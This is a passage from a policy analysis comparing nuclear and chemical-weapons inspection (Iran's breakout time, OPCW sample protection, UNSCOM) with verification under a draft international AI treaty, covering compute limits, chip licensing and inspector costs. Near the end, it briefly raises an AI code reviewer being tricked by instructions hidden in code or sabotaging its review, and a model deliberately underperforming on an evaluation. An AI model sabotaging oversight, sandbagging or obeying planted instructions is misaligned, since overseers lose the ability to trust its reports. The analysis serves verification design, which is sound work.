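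Monitoring shrank over the same period. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol in February 2021, and inspectors lost access to the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges. Iran also stopped following the rule that it must give the agency the designs of new facilities as soon as it decides to build them. In June 2022 Iran removed all the cameras and other equipment installed under the deal. The IAEA (2025) says it can never restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges Iran made after that.

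Inspectors still visited the declared enrichment plants almost daily. By 13 June 2025 they estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, and had verified 432.9 kg of it. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that this would be enough for ten weapons by the agency's measure if Iran enriched it further, the same number as in the table.

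Iran also had more than 20,000 centrifuges in 125 cascades (linked groups of machines), according to IAEA figures reported by Iran International. Even if every machine had been as slow as an IR-1, together they could have done the last 114 SWU for one bomb in a little over two days, and many were much faster. In July 2024 Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State, put the breakout time at one or two weeks.

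None of this enrichment broke Iran's safeguards agreement, which sets no maximum level. When the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, it cited Iran's failure since 2019 to explain undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites. The breach that the Board could prove concerned a programme that had ended two decades earlier. The Board called Iran's growing stock of highly enriched uranium a serious concern but did not list it as a violation. Iran could therefore lawfully come within days of producing weapons-grade uranium while inspectors watched.

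Iran replied that it would open a new enrichment site and install better centrifuges at its Fordow plant, DW reported. It declared the new plant, at Isfahan, the same day. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities that morning, and the United States joined on 22 June.

### What inspectors know now

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of June 2025, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September the IAEA and Iran agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume, but Iran cancelled that agreement in November after the agency's Board passed another resolution. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the intense phase of the war wound down in April.

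Inspectors have visited the Bushehr power plant since then, but not the bombed sites. In its report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. Inspectors cannot locate the 440.9 kg or another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reported that Iranian officials said in 2025 that the country was no longer enriching uranium, but that the stock enriched to 60 per cent probably survived the first strikes. The IAEA believes more than 200 kg of that stock remains at one site.

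The agency does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran could finish the enrichment in a small plant. Assuming a rough figure of 5 SWU a year for an advanced centrifuge, one cascade of 160 machines could turn 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent into material for a bomb in less than eight weeks. For more than five years the agency has been unable to count the centrifuges Iran makes, so it cannot rule out a hidden cascade.

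*Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (The Times of Israel, 2026) reports that Iran's nuclear chief says the IAEA cannot demand access to sites it will not defend from attack. Iran's president has offered verification as part of a wider deal. The strikes damaged Iran's capacity, but other governments now know much less about that capacity than they did on 12 June 2025.

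### The right to peaceful use

Capacity limits are hard to reconcile with Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which guarantees the right to peaceful use of nuclear energy without capping enrichment or stocks. Iran therefore argues that it may enrich uranium as it chooses, provided its material stays in peaceful use. Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Brazil, which also have no nuclear weapons, have enriched uranium without limits like those the 2015 deal placed on Iran.

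The limits also left Iran dependent on Russia for fuel for its Bushehr reactor, because its 5,060 permitted centrifuges could do less than 5 per cent of the work needed to fuel one large reactor. A plant large enough to replace the Russian fuel could have made material for a bomb from natural uranium in about 20 days, so Iran could not have had both its own fuel supply and a year's breakout time.

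One reply is that Article IV protects only peaceful use that conforms with the promise not to acquire weapons, and a state that has hidden nuclear work must do more to earn trust. Another is that Iran accepted the limits voluntarily in return for sanctions relief. The negotiators wrote that the deal should not set a precedent for other states. This protected the general right to peaceful use, but it also meant that no other state had to accept similar limits.

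The Security Council went further than the deal, demanding in 2006 that Iran suspend all enrichment. The Council's old resolutions returned in September 2025, although Iran, Russia and China dispute that they are in force.

An AI treaty could avoid some of this argument by setting capacity limits for every member from the start. Scher and colleagues' draft already sets limits on FLOP and on chips outside declared facilities. But it does not limit the number of chips inside a declared facility, where breakout would happen.

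### Breakout time for a data centre

If the 10,000-chip data centre were fully redirected to prohibited work, it would reach the draft's 10^24 FLOP limit in about 2.3 days. The strictest detection goal in nuclear safeguards is one month, and even a weekly balance of computing power could come after the run had ended.

Many existing models already exceed 10^24 FLOP, so crossing that limit is not the same as building a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities. If those abilities required 10^26 FLOP, the same data centre would need 233 days, and one with 100,000 chips would need 23 days. A coalition would have a reasonable chance of noticing and responding within 233 days. Nuclear inspectors know roughly how much uranium a bomb needs, but an AI agency would have to plan for breakout without knowing how much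 training a dangerous model needs.

The operator might be able to start from an existing model. The public models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took around 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to Scher and colleagues. If a prohibited model needed 10^25 FLOP and the operator could build directly on gpt-oss-120B, half the work would be done, and the 10,000-chip site could do the rest in less than 12 days. The hospital group's exempt model would also give its owner a head start, but the size of that head start would depend on how much of the training had been on ordinary text. Enrichment can be measured in separative work, but there is no agreed measure of how much training on X-rays adds to a model's general ability.

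A limit on stocks would not help much with public AI models. Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia in December 2015 to get below its 300 kg limit. But a government cannot give up a public model, because anyone can download another copy.

For a model that is already dangerous to use, the breakout time would be almost zero. Its owner could move chips from answering doctors' questions to automating AI research within minutes, without training the model further.

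### What longer breakout times would cost exempt users

Scher and colleagues consider the objection that their treaty leaves too little time because it lets countries keep their AI chips. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that supply them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues did not propose this because they wanted to preserve the safe use of existing models, and they are optimistic that strong verification and the will to enforce the rules would be enough.

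A less drastic measure would be to limit chip production or the number of chips at each site. But for a site to need a year to reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP, it could hold only about 64 H100s, and the hospital group's run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would then take three years. With 775 chips the group could finish in three months, but it could also reach the limit in one month. With any number of chips, it could reach the limit in a third of the time its exempt run would take. A production limit would also make chips scarcer for every user, including those who never train a model, and would do little about chips already in service.

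Another proposal is to slow the connections between chips. *Article VII*, in a version of the draft published on If Anyone Builds It, the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, lets the agency limit the bandwidth and delay between chips so that inspectors can distinguish permitted inference from prohibited training. Training on thousands of chips requires them to exchange updates to the weights at every step. If 64 chips share one copy of a model with 540 billion weights, each must send about 17 gigabytes of updates per step. That would take a third of a second over a 400-gigabit-per-second connection, but more than two minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If a step normally lasts a few seconds, the chips on the slower connection would spend nearly all their time waiting.

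This limit on communication would have little effect on a small diagnostic model that fits on a single chip, but it would slow the answers of a large model spread over several servers. It would also slow exempt training as much as prohibited training. The agency could lift the limit for an approved run, but the site's breakout time would then be short again until the run ended. Developers are also learning to train with less communication, so the agency would have to tighten the limit over time.

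The same article allows limits on the speed of chips and the precision of their arithmetic. Halving the speed would double the breakout time, but every exempt job would also take twice as long. A limit on low-precision arithmetic would have little effect on engineers who run traditional simulations, since these mostly use 64-bit numbers. It would be a much greater burden on a weather service that also uses AI forecasts.

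If the agency cannot adequately verify how chips are being used, Article VII requires the owner to power them off while inspectors confirm that they stay off. This could happen to an owner who has done nothing wrong, because the inspection methods might be at fault. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, 10,000 idle chips would be worth $310 million, or about $170,000 a day spread over five years, not counting the harm to patients whose scans go unread. The powered-off chips would still exist, much as Iran's surplus centrifuges did in storage under the 2015 deal, and an operator who expelled the inspectors could switch them on again the same day.

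Remote disabling would deal with that case. In one design, each chip would stop working unless the agency regularly sent it a new digital licence. If a licence covered 10^23 FLOP for the whole 10,000-chip site, the operator would need a new one every five or six hours, and an operator who expelled the inspectors would soon run out of licensed computation. But the hospital's diagnostic model would also stop within hours if the connection failed or Washington and Beijing disagreed about the renewal. An attacker could also approve forbidden runs by stealing the agency's signing keys, or shut down legitimate sites around the world by attacking its servers.

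Scher and colleagues say that methods for checking chips remotely are also at an early stage, and that owners could probably get round them if inspectors did not know where the chips were. An owner might decline to install the new firmware (the software built into the chip).

Earlier declarations would burden exempt users much less. The IAEA asks states for design information as soon as they decide to build a nuclear facility, replacing an older rule that required it only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. An AI agency could ask for a data centre's plans before construction. This would not change the breakout time of a finished site, but it would give other governments a chance to object to its size or install monitoring equipment during construction.

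### How long enforcement takes

Extra breakout time helps only if other governments use it. The IAEA cannot itself punish a state. Its Board can find non-compliance and report it to the Security Council, where a binding decision needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member.

An Iranian opposition group exposed secret nuclear sites in August 2002. The IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the UN Security Council in February 2006. The Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006 and kept adding to them until 2010.

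The second referral was slower. The Board made its finding in June 2025, after an investigation that began in 2018. It then put off reporting Iran three times, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), before voting to do so on 9 September 2026 by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions. Russia and China, which can veto new sanctions, voted against. In Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group calls the referral "an exercise in futility".

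Some of this delay was deliberate, because governments were trying to negotiate and a referral might have ended the talks. The old sanctions had also already returned through a faster process. Under the 2015 deal, they would return 30 days after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not stop them. Britain, France and Germany complained on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions were back a month later.

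The table compares these delays with what the 10,000-chip data centre could compute in the meantime.

| Response to Iran | Time taken | FLOP the data centre could do in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic return of sanctions, 2025 | 30 days | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Non-compliance finding to first sanctions, 2005–06 | 15 months | 2 × 10^26 |
| Non-compliance finding to Security Council report, 2025–26 | 15 months | 2 × 10^26 |
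| Exposure of secret sites to first sanctions, 2002–06 | 52 months | 7 × 10^26 |

Even the fastest response would have allowed a run 13 times the draft's limit. An AI treaty would therefore need penalties that start without a vote, as the returning sanctions did, but within hours, as expiring licences would. Inspectors permanently on site could also order a run to stop, though a government that had decided to break out would ignore them.

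Military force was quicker than any vote. Israel attacked Iran the day after the Board's finding. The AI draft also lets members escalate from diplomacy and sanctions to disrupting a dangerous project. But bombing a data centre would not destroy model weights already copied elsewhere, just as bombing Iran's plants did not reveal where its uranium was. Iran now accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes. A government that expected to be bombed after an adverse finding would have a strong reason to keep AI inspectors out.

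Iran is also much weaker than the two countries that would lead an AI treaty. If the United States or China broke out, the other could retaliate, but the draft's Executive Council could not act against the violator without its consent. Sanctions against either country would also be far more expensive for everyone else, and an attack on its data centres could start a war between nuclear powers. For these two countries, longer breakout times might mainly give the other side time to negotiate or restart its own AI development.

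## Protecting secrets during inspection

Hosts keep inspectors out more often to protect trade secrets than because they fear air strikes. An inspector who confirms that a plant makes only ink solvent might also learn how to make the solvent more cheaply. Both treaty systems therefore let the host hide things that have nothing to do with compliance, but a cheat could use the same rules to hide evidence of a violation.

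### Why the chemical industry backed the treaty

Much of what a chemical company keeps secret is small details, such as the choice of catalyst or the temperature of a reaction. Tucker, in *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban* (2007), cites an official of the American Chemistry Council, the main US chemical trade body, who feared that analysing a single sample would reveal a product's composition and manufacturing process to competitors.

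The industry nevertheless helped write the treaty. During the 1980s trade associations advised the negotiators, and in September 1989 company representatives met officials from more than 60 countries in Canberra and supported a global ban. Around the same time, governments began holding trial inspections at working plants. Mock inspectors tested draft rules and reported to the negotiators in Geneva. The trials let companies find out, before any treaty bound them, which questions they could answer from ordinary business records and which would force them to explain a process.

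Companies also had their own reasons to want a treaty. Iraq made mustard gas and nerve agents in the 1980s with chemicals and equipment from Western firms, which embarrassed the whole industry. Staying outside the treaty would have been expensive, because members restrict their trade in scheduled chemicals with non-members. The American chemical industry's trade association estimated that its companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States did not join. In 1997 it lobbied for the treaty over the objections of senators who warned of industrial espionage, and the Senate approved it.

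A trial inspection of an AI data centre would not need a treaty either. One willing company and officials from two governments could hold one now.

### Limits on what inspectors may learn

Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, inspectors may ask only for what they need and may not record unrelated things they see. Their reports contain only facts relevant to compliance. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, and they must not disclose secrets even after that. The most sensitive plans and photographs can stay locked up at the plant.

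If a secret leaks, the Director-General must investigate and can discipline the person responsible or, in a serious case, waive their legal immunity. The organisation accepts no liability for its staff's breaches, so a company could not expect it to pay for a stolen process.

A plant that makes Schedule 2 chemicals, such as the thiodiglycol maker, normally also has a facility agreement, a negotiated document that sets out which areas inspectors may enter and how they take samples. According to the training manual from India's National Authority, the areas open to inspection include the outside of the reaction vessels and the pipes running to and from them. Schedule 3 and unscheduled plants have no such agreements, and the host and the inspectors agree on any wider access.

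On the day of the inspection, the company can remove unrelated papers from an office, cover equipment with a sheet, log off computers or limit how many inspectors enter a room. UKNA also describes "random selective access", in which the inspectors choose a few items to examine from a larger set. Suppose an office has 40 filing cabinets and the inspectors may open any four. If half the cabinets contain evidence of cheating, the inspectors have about a 95 per cent chance of finding some. If only one does, the chance is 10 per cent. The method protects secrets well, but it works best against cheats who leave evidence in many places.

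When the inspectors finish, British officials check that they have erased their hard drives and are taking nothing without the company's consent. UKNA advises companies to use these protections sparingly, because routine use would arouse suspicion. A company that hides too much risks the "uncertainty" finding.

Tucker thought the industry's fears were exaggerated, because the OPCW had handled vast amounts of confidential information without a significant breach. That record is reassuring, even though it covers only the treaty's early years and would not include leaks that nobody noticed.

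### Software that reports only listed chemicals

Sampling could reveal business secrets, because a mass spectrometer normally records everything in the sample. According to NIST, the US government's measurement institute, the possible loss of such secrets was a critical issue for the United States and many other countries. *A data analysis routine to protect confidential information during GC-MS analysis* reports that the commission that prepared the OPCW's work wanted instruments that could suppress any sign of chemicals unrelated to the inspection.

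In 1995, NIST chemist Steve Stein began developing the matching software that inspectors use, now called AMDIS. In its "blinded" mode, it reports only listed chemicals, and inspectors cannot see the raw data. A secret additive in the ink-solvent plant's sample would not appear in the results.

An unlisted poison, such as the epibatidine in the Navalny case, would not appear either. Tucker notes that a government planning to cheat would have a strong incentive to use one. The OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis LAB* also acknowledges that this restricted mode can prevent chemists from fully identifying a sample's contents.

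Tucker would rather have inspectors use the open mode and protect secrets physically, by leaving the samples and contaminated parts at the plant and erasing the data. The open mode could also help an innocent company, because comparing the sample with a larger library reduces the risk of mistaking a harmless compound for a weapon. In a challenge inspection about a suspected new agent, inspectors could insist on the open mode, and if the host refused, the refusal would go into the report.

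Countries have added protections of their own. The US Senate made it a condition of ratification that no sample leave the United States for analysis, and India adopted a similar rule. These rules exclude foreign laboratories, whose tests could confirm a disputed result more credibly than tests in the accused country.

### Managed access at nuclear sites

Managed access is inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets while still answering the inspectors' question. Under Article 7 of the Additional Protocol, a state can ask for it to protect commercial secrets, to keep a site physically secure, or to stop the spread of information that would help others build a bomb. For example, an IAEA inspector who studied a centrifuge closely could take home knowledge that the Non-Proliferation Treaty is meant to contain. The limits must still allow the agency to give credible assurance that the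 place has no undeclared nuclear work. Managed access keeps inspectors on the site, unlike the submarine-fuel clause, which takes material out of inspection altogether.

In 2004, Brazil, which has no Additional Protocol, was in a dispute with inspectors over panels it had put around the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant to protect their design. After months of talks, the inspectors accepted a view of the surrounding pipes and connections instead. Inspectors can check an enrichment plant without seeing its machines because they can check the uranium that goes in and comes out.

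Iran's Parchin military site was harder to inspect. The IAEA asked for access in early 2012, and satellite pictures then showed extensive building work at the site. Under a procedure the two sides agreed on in 2015, Iranian staff took the swipe samples while the agency watched by camera. Laboratories found two particles of processed uranium, too few to prove that nuclear work had taken place. The three years of delay and rebuilding probably damaged the evidence more than letting Iran take the samples did, though critics objected mainly to the latter.

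### The UN inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, a special UN commission, UNSCOM, searched Iraq for chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles. It borrowed most of its inspectors from governments and relied on those governments for intelligence. Iraq kept moving evidence to hide it from the inspectors, so from 1996 UNSCOM also listened to the radio traffic of Iraqi security units.

In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence agencies had used the inspectors' equipment and cover to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, partly without UNSCOM's knowledge. Unnamed American officials confirmed some of this. Richard Butler, who headed UNSCOM, denied that it had spied for any country.

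UNSCOM's inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British aircraft bombed the country, and UNSCOM never returned. The Security Council replaced it a year later with a body that employed its own staff, but inspectors did not return until November 2002. Iraq had obstructed UNSCOM for years before the reports appeared, so the spying does not explain its cheating. But the reports supported Iraq's complaint that the inspectors worked for its enemies.

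OPCW inspectors may not pass on what they learn to their own governments. The American and Chinese inspectors in the AI draft would be more like UNSCOM's staff, who were on loan from governments. Washington and Beijing may insist on this arrangement, since neither is likely to trust a neutral agency to approve training runs, but they would then have to expect each inspector to report home.

### What is secret in a data centre

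A visitor to a chemical plant can learn a good deal by looking around. In a data centre, an inspector standing next to a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group. Letting inspectors walk through therefore puts few of the owner's secrets at risk but does little to verify compliance. Useful inspection requires access to the code, the data or the model, which the owner most wants to protect.

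The OPCW classifies confidential information by how much damage its disclosure could do and how much advantage it could give someone else (OPCW 2008). By those criteria, an AI company's secrets vary widely in sensitivity.

| Secret | What a thief gains | Who could be harmed |
|---|---|---|
| A process for making a solvent | A cheaper product, after building a plant | The company |
| Records of users' requests | Private questions and answers | The users |
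| Training data | Material for a similar model | The company, and patients if the data include their records |
| Training code | Methods that may save a great deal of computation | The company, and everyone if the treaty prohibits the method |
| Weights | The finished model, ready to run | The company, and everyone if the model has abilities that the ban is meant to prevent |

Stealing a model's weights is more like stealing centrifuge drawings than a solvent recipe, because the theft itself can spread what the treaty controls. Someone who could never get permission for a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP could copy the hospital group's finished model and retrain it. The AI draft increases this risk by letting the agency ask for copies of a model during a monitored run. Scher doubts that company security would keep out a well-resourced government, and an agency that stored models from many companies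 would be a more attractive target.

A model's weights take up a lot of space, so limits on the connections between chips would slow down theft as well as training. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving a group of, for example, 128 chips only enough outside bandwidth to carry users' text. If the chips produce 10,000 tokens a second, or about 40 kilobytes of text, sending out a model with 540 billion weights at that speed would take about ten months. A visitor could take the weights out much faster, since a memory card smaller than a thumbnail can hold the whole file. Searching inspectors as they leave would therefore matter more at a data centre than at a solvent plant.

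An important training method may take up only a few lines of code, which an inspector could remember. A five-year secrecy agreement like the OPCW's would probably outlast the commercial value of most AI methods, but not the danger from a prohibited one.

### Hiding secrets without hiding a violation

The simplest safeguard is to let inspectors study everything on site and remove nothing. But then they can't re-examine the material at home with better tools or other experts. A cheat could hide violations well enough that finding them takes longer than the visit, then alter the files afterwards. Inspectors could detect the alteration by taking away a hash of each file, which reveals nothing useful about the contents. The files would stay on site in sealed storage. The owner could still destroy them, so a missing file would have to count against the owner.

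A second option is for the company to supervise inspectors while they read the training data and to log every document they open. This makes copying harder, but it also lets the company learn what the inspectors suspect. The inspectors could hide their interest by requesting 50 random documents for each one they want. Letting the company withhold documents as too sensitive is a larger danger. The hospital group might reasonably ask to keep back 1 per cent of its data, such as psychiatric records. For a dataset the size of DeepSeek-V3's, that is about 148 billion tokens, half of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. A company that wanted to cheat would put all the forbidden text there, and no random sample of the rest would find it. Software would have to check the withheld part without displaying it.

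Automated code review, the closest AI counterpart to the blinded mass spectrometer, would extend that idea to research. In Scher's version, an AI system reads a company's code, experiment logs and research documents, and gives inspectors only a finding, such as that a program contains a new training algorithm. Because inspectors never see the code, they cannot catch a problem that the software misses.

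The draft's whitelist of approved techniques could make this gap smaller than the chemical one. AMDIS does not report substances it cannot identify, but the code reviewer could report any method that is not on the whitelist. This would cause more false alarms, and each one would expose some code to a human. If a company made 2,000 code changes a day and the software wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of them, inspectors would have to read ten a day.

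A cheater could withhold some code from the AI reviewer or trick it, for example with instructions hidden in the code, and the AI might even sabotage the review. Inspectors could test the AI by planting forbidden code in the material it reviews, much as the OPCW tests laboratories with undisclosed chemicals. They would also need proof that the reviewed code was the code running on the chips.

Software could screen users' requests in the same way, so nobody would have to read a patient's questions. Scher expects that companies could easily add AI research to the kinds of misuse they already screen for, but would find it hard to prove to outsiders that the screening covers every request.

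Giving inspectors less physical access to military sites leaves the largest gap in verification. Automated checks cover only the chips that carry them, so inspectors kept outside a building could not see a second room of unmonitored chips. A government would also have an incentive to declare more of its data centres sensitive. Measuring a site's electricity supply puts an upper limit on how many chips it could run, but that limit is too high to be useful. A site drawing 3 megawatts could run at most about 4,300 H100s, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in under six days. A site's total supply would have to stay below about 45 kilowatts to guarantee that it could not reach 10^24 FLOP within a year, and few military data centres are that small.

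Inspectors could instead stay outside and check what passes through the gate. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors spent 13 years checking what left a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. This would be harder with AI chips, because a server holding eight of them fits in the back of a car, while a missile stage fills a railway wagon. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) recommends keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. A treaty could go further and ban AI chips from any building that inspectors may not enter, though armed forces that rely on AI would resist this.

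### How ready the tools are

Harack and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions. They suppose that developers can split training between distant data centres, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to regulate even that. They call the conflict between openness and security the central political challenge for some of the agreements they examine. Four of their estimates are relevant here:

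| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling AI resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A ban with exemptions depends on the third row. One way to reach that "yes" is to install special verification hardware in data centres and build at least one data centre that all sides have checked and trust. The five-year estimate therefore depends on political decisions as much as on engineering, and the five years would start only when governments committed themselves.

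The most developed tool is confidential computing, which some current Nvidia chips already support. An inspection could use it as follows:

1. Both governments read and approve a checking program.
2. The chip loads the program and uses a secret key to sign a statement identifying it.
3. The company checks the statement and sends in its weights or data in encrypted form.
4. The program runs in a protected area that neither side can read, and releases only the agreed answer.

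For the hospital group, the result might be a single line confirming that the model scored below its permitted maximum. This would keep the weights hidden from inspectors and the test questions hidden from the company. Inspectors would still have to trust the test, since a model could deliberately underperform as easily inside a protected area as outside one.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers the technology usable today at limited scale for computations of low sensitivity. Highly sensitive work would require serious investment in data-centre security and probably a few years of intense effort. Scher and Thiergart also warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a government with large resources. Commercial users mostly want protection from a dishonest cloud company, but under a treaty the suspected cheat might be a state that owns the chips and can take them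 apart. China would have to rely on an American company's hardware. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in one of the company's chips, which Nvidia denied.

Scher and Thiergart see more promise in adding a separate secure processor to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. They estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Until something like this works, they would rely on physical access, which companies and armed forces most want to limit. The hospital group could probably accept confidential computing for its patients' scans now. Its model weights would need stronger protection, because foreign governments might want them too.

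## Designs for AI inspection that borrow from the treaties, and the case against them

Chips that could prove to a suspicious government what they have been used for are still years away, so some researchers have looked for treaty methods that could work sooner. Others think the treaties are a poor source of methods for inspecting AI.

### Which of the IAEA's tools could work for AI

Krawec went through the IAEA's methods one by one because critics usually reject the idea of an "IAEA for AI" as a whole. She takes no side on whether the world needs one. The IAEA judges a state by comparing the state's own reports with what inspectors collect and with information from other sources, such as news articles or other governments. Krawec listed 24 tools for gathering this information and looked for an AI counterpart to each, both for building models and for computing power. She then asked how hard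 each counterpart would be to build, whether it would need several governments, who would want it, and whether it could start within a year.

She rates monitoring of public sources highest of the three tools she discusses in detail. Twice a day, IAEA software searches the web for news, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts that match a list of nuclear keywords. It tags each item by country, facility and stage of fuel production, and predicts how relevant it is. Analysts then spend five minutes to an hour a day correcting the entries for their countries. An AI version could collect model releases, patents, research papers and records of chip shipments. A research group with enough money could build it without permission from any government or company.

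Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. Some states tell the IAEA about trade that their agreements do not cover, or report monthly when the rules require only annual reports. AI companies already publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks, and could add incident reports or summaries of the computation they used. Such reporting depends on the companies' goodwill, though Krawec thinks the threat of stricter laws might encourage it. Hardware inventories get a low rating because only an agency with legal powers could demand them.

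These ratings measure how easily someone could set up each tool. Rating the tools by how much they could prove about an exempt model would probably reverse the order. A public database might reveal that a hospital group was advertising for chip designers, but not what was in its training data. The IAEA can follow up a suspicious paper by asking to visit the institute that published it, but a database run by volunteers would have no inspectors to send.

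Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, sort ten methods by whose consent they need. Five need none from the suspected country: satellite images, informants, energy monitoring, customs records and financial records. Three need the host country to let inspectors into data centres, chip factories or AI companies. The other two, location tracking and automatic reporting by chips, need rules on how manufacturers design the hardware. Wasil and colleagues also describe how a government might evade each method, for example by putting a data centre inside a power plant to hide its electricity use. The five methods that need no consent mostly help find buildings and purchases. Confirming that a model is for medical use requires interviews, document checks and code reviews inside the company, which the host country can refuse.

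Baker is more hopeful, at least about rules for large training runs on specialised chips. He thinks that, with enough preparation, governments could reduce each of the main obstacles (secrecy, cost and the lack of legal precedent) to a level they have already managed with nuclear weapons. Nearly all states have told inspectors where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Each of the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of a weaker one. International inspectors started with research reactors before they covered all of a state's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones.

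Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited verification system for AI that governments could expand quickly. Governments had time to correct the nuclear system's failures because Iraq had not finished a bomb when inspectors discovered its programme. They would have time to do the same with AI only if verification started before anyone could build what it was meant to prevent.

### What 33 arms treaties suggest

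Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms treaties from 1959 to 2015. Their paper, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, compares treaties whose members inspect each other with those that use an international organisation. The analysis, done for Uppsala University, came out of a two-day research event in April 2026.

Treaties with many members used inspectors from an international body 47.4 per cent of the time, compared with 4.9 per cent for treaties between two states, where the states inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. Hundreds of states would struggle to organise inspections of one another, and a government finds it harder to dismiss an international body's findings as political. International inspectors used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by other states.

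The AI draft is unusual by this record because it would seek members all over the world but have American and Chinese inspectors approve training runs. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would prefer a new organisation modelled on the OPCW. Their figures show which arrangements governments have been willing to sign, but give little evidence about which ones catch more cheating. Thirty Americans living beside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk did a good job of checking that no banned missile left it.

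The Uppsala design has three layers. A monitoring network would continuously collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, along with anything companies volunteered. Inspectors would visit sites when the data looked wrong or a member asked, and would routinely visit the most important sites. In the third layer, an unexplained anomaly in computing power would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, which under the chemical convention starts with an accusation. The inspection would therefore not depend on a government being willing to accuse a violator with a powerful ally.

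This would remove one reason why no member has ever requested a challenge inspection. But an automatic trigger also has to allow for ordinary errors. Suppose an agency checks the computing accounts of 200 data centres every week, and errors in the accounts have a standard deviation of 1 per cent of capacity. Suppose also that it can investigate at most 200 false alarms a year, about as many inspections as the OPCW carries out at chemical plants. The agency would then have to set the trigger so high that a site secretly using 1 per cent of its capacity would set it off only about one week in seven.

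At a 10,000-chip site, a 1 per cent leak takes 234 days to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. If the errors vary independently from week to week, the trigger would almost certainly go off before then. At a site with 100,000 chips, the leak takes 23 days, and the chance of an alarm in three weekly checks is only about 37 per cent. The trigger would also miss a hospital that used its permitted computation to teach a medical model something else, because its total computation would match the declaration.

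### Inspectors and their pay

Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the OPCW's inspectorate at about 100 people. They count about 3,000 IAEA verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. Their facility count is nearly twice the one Scher and colleagues quote, probably because it includes places that hold only small amounts of nuclear material.

By one estimate, inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Few private companies compete for people who can measure plutonium, but AI companies would try to hire good AI inspectors. The OPCW already loses experienced people because it limits its staff to seven years of service.

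The table estimates the pay bill for inspectors at 200 data centres. It assumes that one post staffed day and night takes five people.

| Arrangement | Inspectors | Pay at $130,000 each | Pay at $500,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two resident inspectors at each site, as at American nuclear power plants | 400 | $52 million | $200 million |
| One American and one Chinese inspector on duty at all hours | 2,000 | $260 million | $1 billion |

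Even the smaller arrangement needs four times as many inspectors as the OPCW has. The most expensive one would cost about as much each year as 32,000 H100 chips at 2025 prices. The United States and China could afford this, and they would have to pay it, because Article III of the draft requires members of the Executive Council to fund the agency's regular budget and the council starts with only those two countries. This would spare poorer members the expense but give the two countries another way to put pressure on the agency.

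Finding 2,000 qualified people could be harder than paying them. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which compares five security agreements, suggests that an AI agency might attract better staff if it did more than policing, such as running its own research on safe AI. Researchers who helped design the tests would also be better at noticing when a company had found a way around them.

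### The case against an IAEA for AI

Many of the critics come from the nuclear field or from national security and know the treaties well. In *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) argue that the materials in a nuclear weapon leave traces that inspectors can measure, whereas AI is mostly software, which people copy freely and use for almost everything. They conclude that safeguards like the IAEA's would not work for AI.

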